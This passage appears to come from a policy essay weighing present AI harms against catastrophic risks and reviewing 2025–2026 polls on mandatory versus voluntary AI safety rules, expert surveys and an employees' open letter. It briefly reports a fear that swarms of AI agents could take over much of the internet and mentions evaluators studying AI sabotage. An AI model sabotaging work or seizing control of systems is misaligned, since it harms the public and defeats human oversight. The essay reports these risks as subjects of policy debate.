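People who want more attention to present harms usually start with the scale of those harms and the evidence for them. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite some estimates that more than a billion people already use generative AI, so even a small average loss of skill or attention could add up to a large total harm. Researchers can also observe these harms now. Funders who focus on disasters that have never happened may leave actual victims without help and give companies a chance to talk about how powerful their products will become.

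People who want more work on catastrophic risks reply that an irreversible disaster leaves no chance to study the harm before acting. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that cyber risks had already arrived and that biological risks, then serious risks from autonomous AI, might soon follow. By September he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He runs a company that sells such systems, so he gains when people believe they are powerful. But the break-in at Hugging Face that summer makes his worry harder to dismiss as marketing.

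Much of the dispute depends on a probability that nobody knows. Suppose a disaster would kill a million people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in the next decade. The expected number of deaths is 1,000. If a research grant would cut the chance by one hundredth of its current value, it saves 10 lives on average. Another grant of the same size, spent on preventing suicides among chatbot users, might save 30, three times as many. If the chance of disaster is instead 1 in 100, the first grant saves 100 lives on average, more than three times as many as the second.

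Counting papers or dollars cannot settle such a difference, because the comparison also depends on how much an additional grant would achieve, which may be a lot in a field with ten papers a year. A neglected subject can therefore deserve the next grant even if it is less important overall. For the same reason, catastrophic risks may be underfunded relative to their size even though they already receive more philanthropic money than deskilling does.

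Access may also influence which risks get studied. METR's team inside Anthropic can study how the company trains and protects its models, but it cannot see customer data. Although Anthropic has good reasons to protect its customers' privacy, researchers would need records of how people use a chatbot over months to find out whether they are losing skills or becoming dependent. Unless Anthropic finds a way to share such records safely, its embedded evaluators will be much better placed to investigate sabotage than dependence.

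## What voters, experts and AI workers say they want

Developers, funders and governments choose most of the tests and write most of the rules, but the public bears much of the risk. Polls clearly show that most Americans want mandatory safety rules. Their answers about who should set those rules depend much more on how the pollster asks.

### Mandatory or voluntary

The most direct comparison is in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), where likely voters chose required over voluntary government review of the most capable models by almost three to one. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Republican voters a similar question about testing, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). Rutgers University asked a broader question, whether regulation should be strict or minimal, in *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but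 They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

| Sponsor and date | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 US likely voters | Required or voluntary review of the most capable models | 65% required, 22% voluntary |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May 2026 | US Republican voters | Mandatory testing, voluntary testing or release without testing | 71% mandatory, 17% voluntary, 12% no testing |
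| Rutgers University, August 2026 | Americans | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% strict, 25% minimal |

The AI Policy Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation both have a stake in the answer. TIME describes the institute as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. The institute also recruited its respondents from online panels that people choose to join. Its 4.2-point margin of error accounts for random sampling error but not for any difference between those people and other voters.

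University surveys also found clear majorities for more regulation. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens, of whom 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26 percent about the right amount and 8 percent too much. Even among Republicans, 53 percent said too little. Advocacy groups may have enlarged the majorities in their own polls through their choice of questions, but most respondents would probably have favored more regulation anyway.

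Most Americans already supported AI regulation before the break-ins of summer 2026. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 68 percent said the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety (Ipsos, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 2025). Young voters were less supportive than others in the AI Policy Institute's survey, where only 50 percent of those aged 18 to 34 preferred required review.

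Support for regulation extends well beyond the United States. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including Brazil, India and Nigeria, for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Seventy percent thought AI regulation was necessary, and 43 percent thought existing laws were adequate. This is weaker evidence on the choice between binding and voluntary rules, because "regulation" can mean many things and the question did not offer voluntary standards as the alternative.

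### Who should write the rules

When the AI Policy Institute made voters choose, 62 percent preferred government-led safety standards and 24 percent company-led ones. But in a 2025 Gallup question that evidently allowed more than one answer, 54 percent said the US government should make the rules and 53 percent said companies should work together on a shared set. Those figures add up to more than 100 percent, so some people must have chosen both. Wanting both is coherent, since the EU's code of practice also combines a legal duty with detail that companies helped to draft.

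Only 16 percent of Gallup's respondents would let each company create its own rules, as companies did with the first safety frameworks. Seventy-two percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release.

Respondents to a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults also favored having companies and government manage AI together, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. In December 2025, Fox News found voters generally divided. Men and people over 65 preferred that Congress take control of AI development, while women and younger voters thought the industry should monitor its own products.

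People are more suspicious when a company proposes the law. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, 43 percent said that regulations drafted by the industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9 percent said they were mainly designed to protect the public. Anthropic's draft federal law would face this suspicion whatever its merits.

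Polls seem to conflict on whether voters want the federal government or the states to regulate AI. The Annenberg survey found that 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI, but Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group, reports that voters trust states over the federal government to regulate it by more than three to one. Voters could want Congress to lead in principle but trust their state legislatures more at present. In an AI Policy Institute poll that allowed for this view, half of respondents would let states regulate until Congress acts, 20 percent would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 16 percent would bar them from regulating AI.

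### How the alternatives change the answer

Question wording affected support for a ban on local data centers in the AI Policy Institute's survey. When the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent of voters chose the ban, compared with 38 percent when the alternative was data centers with AI guardrails. The guardrails also included job protections such as worker retraining, so some voters may have preferred that option for reasons unrelated to safety.

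The survey's most striking result, that voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, should also be read with caution. The mandatory option promised to prevent bioweapons and keep AI under human control, while the other option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. Few defenders of voluntary guidance would describe their position that way. Voters also preferred required review to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent, a result more relevant to the actual dispute.

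Poll answers can depend even more on whether the question states a downside than on which alternative it offers. In September 2026, Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults whether it was more important for the US to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Seventy-three percent chose safe and responsible development and 23 percent chose staying ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) had asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let countries like China take the lead. Forty-three percent said limited regulation was the bigger risk, 33 percent said strict rules were, and 23 percent were not sure.

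The lead was 50 points in one poll but only 10 in the other. The wording cannot explain the whole gap, because the samples differed and the summer's incidents came between the two polls. But people can easily favor "safe and responsible" development when the question doesn't mention a law. Napolitan's question, by contrast, mentioned strict government regulation and a downside to it.

The range of answers also affects poll results. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 percent said AI was having a negative effect on society and 11 percent a positive one, while the other half were unsure or did not answer. A month later, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported by Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) found 57 percent calling AI bad for society and 42 percent calling it good. Both shares are unlikely to have grown that much in a month because opinions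 changed. The more likely explanation is that the October poll left almost nobody undecided.

### What the exit polls measured

These opinions seemed to influence the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. Lau and colleagues wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy, but that the form of that policy was still unclear.

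NBC planned interviews outside more than 450 polling places in 15 states and expected its national sample to exceed 75,000 voters, according to Blaze Media's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026). But neither question measured support for a particular safety law.

The 56 percent figure combines two subjects, but Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, say the question was about data centers alone. They break the figure down into 23 percent who said "crucial" and 33 percent who said "major", and report that 76 percent would oppose a new data center in their community.

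People who oppose data centers mostly give local reasons. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Thirteen percent expressed broad distrust of AI or its industry. A law that made developers test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons would do nothing about water supplies or electricity prices. Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centers. They were deciding on actual rules, but for buildings rather than AI models.

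In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 people, about a quarter called AI a crucial factor in their vote, while about nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). Voters can name many factors, and their answers don't show what they want done about each one.

The two-thirds figure reflects people's predictions about AI's effects. Someone who expects more harm than good might want mandatory testing, a ban, protection for workers or, if they think no law will help, nothing at all. Someone who expects more good than harm might still want strict tests, as most people do for medicines.

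### Experts and briefed voters

AI experts are about as likely as the public to worry that regulation will be too weak. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts found through lists of authors and speakers at AI conferences. Fifty-six percent of the experts, and 58 percent of the public, were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far, though the two groups could still want quite different laws.

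*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports an older, more detailed survey. Schuett and colleagues, some of whom later wrote the proposal for mandatory principles, asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what the leading developers should do. Fifty-one replied, and 98% of respondents agreed that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit their models.

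That survey shows considerable agreement on good practice among people close to the subject, but not on whether to make it mandatory. Its statements were about what should be done, and an expert could agree with all of them and still oppose a law requiring any of it. The researchers also chose whom to invite, and people who care about safety may have been more willing to reply.

Most people answer poll questions about AI rules with little preparation, so in a 2024 survey, researchers at the University of Maryland first briefed voters on several proposals and showed them arguments for and against each. Eighty-one percent then supported government testing of AI programs before use, and 77 percent supported audits of programs already in use. In a later survey by the university, 78 percent of respondents and 82 percent of Republicans supported audits.

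These results suggest that support can persist after people hear objections. The Maryland survey was still less demanding than a citizens' assembly, whose members meet, question experts and have to agree on recommendations. Survey participants did not have to decide who would pay for the audits or what an auditor would be allowed to see.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", two months before Amodei published an essay with a similar title. The signatories chose to take part, so the letter doesn't show how many employees disagreed, which a survey of a random sample could have estimated.

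The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of what the typical employee thinks. If 22,000 people could have signed, the signers would be 5 percent of them, but the other 95 percent might include opponents, people who never saw the letter and people who agreed but feared for their careers. Selection also happens earlier, because people who expect AI to become extremely powerful may be more likely to join a frontier developer.

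The letter still deserves attention because some employees see test results and internal disputes that outsiders cannot. Those who own shares may also lose money if development slows, and testimony against one's own interest is usually more credible. Their testimony would be most useful if they described specific problems that an evaluator could check. Readers cannot tell from a signature alone whether the signer had seen internal evidence or was relying on public reports.

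### What majority support adds to a rule

A binding rule imposes costs on companies and leaves everyone else with whatever risk it still allows. Majority support helps justify both. How much growth a country should give up for a smaller chance of disaster is partly a question of values, on which engineers and economists have no special authority. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

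Broad support also weakens the complaint that safety laws are the project of a few wealthy funders or of companies trying to burden their rivals. But a poll carries less legitimacy than a law that elected representatives have debated and can be voted out for. An American majority also cannot speak for people elsewhere who use the same models or might be harmed when those models fail.

Whether a rule works is a factual question on which most respondents have no evidence, and many seem to know this. In one poll, 63 percent of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. Two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*.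 People can consistently want a mandatory rule and doubt that officials will enforce it well.

Popular measures can also fail for reasons that voters cannot see. In Verasight's survey, 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment. The chemical industry adopted a similar measure, outside certification, but researchers found no discernible effect on its pollution. More public support would not have changed that result, because the auditors checked companies' management systems rather than their emissions.
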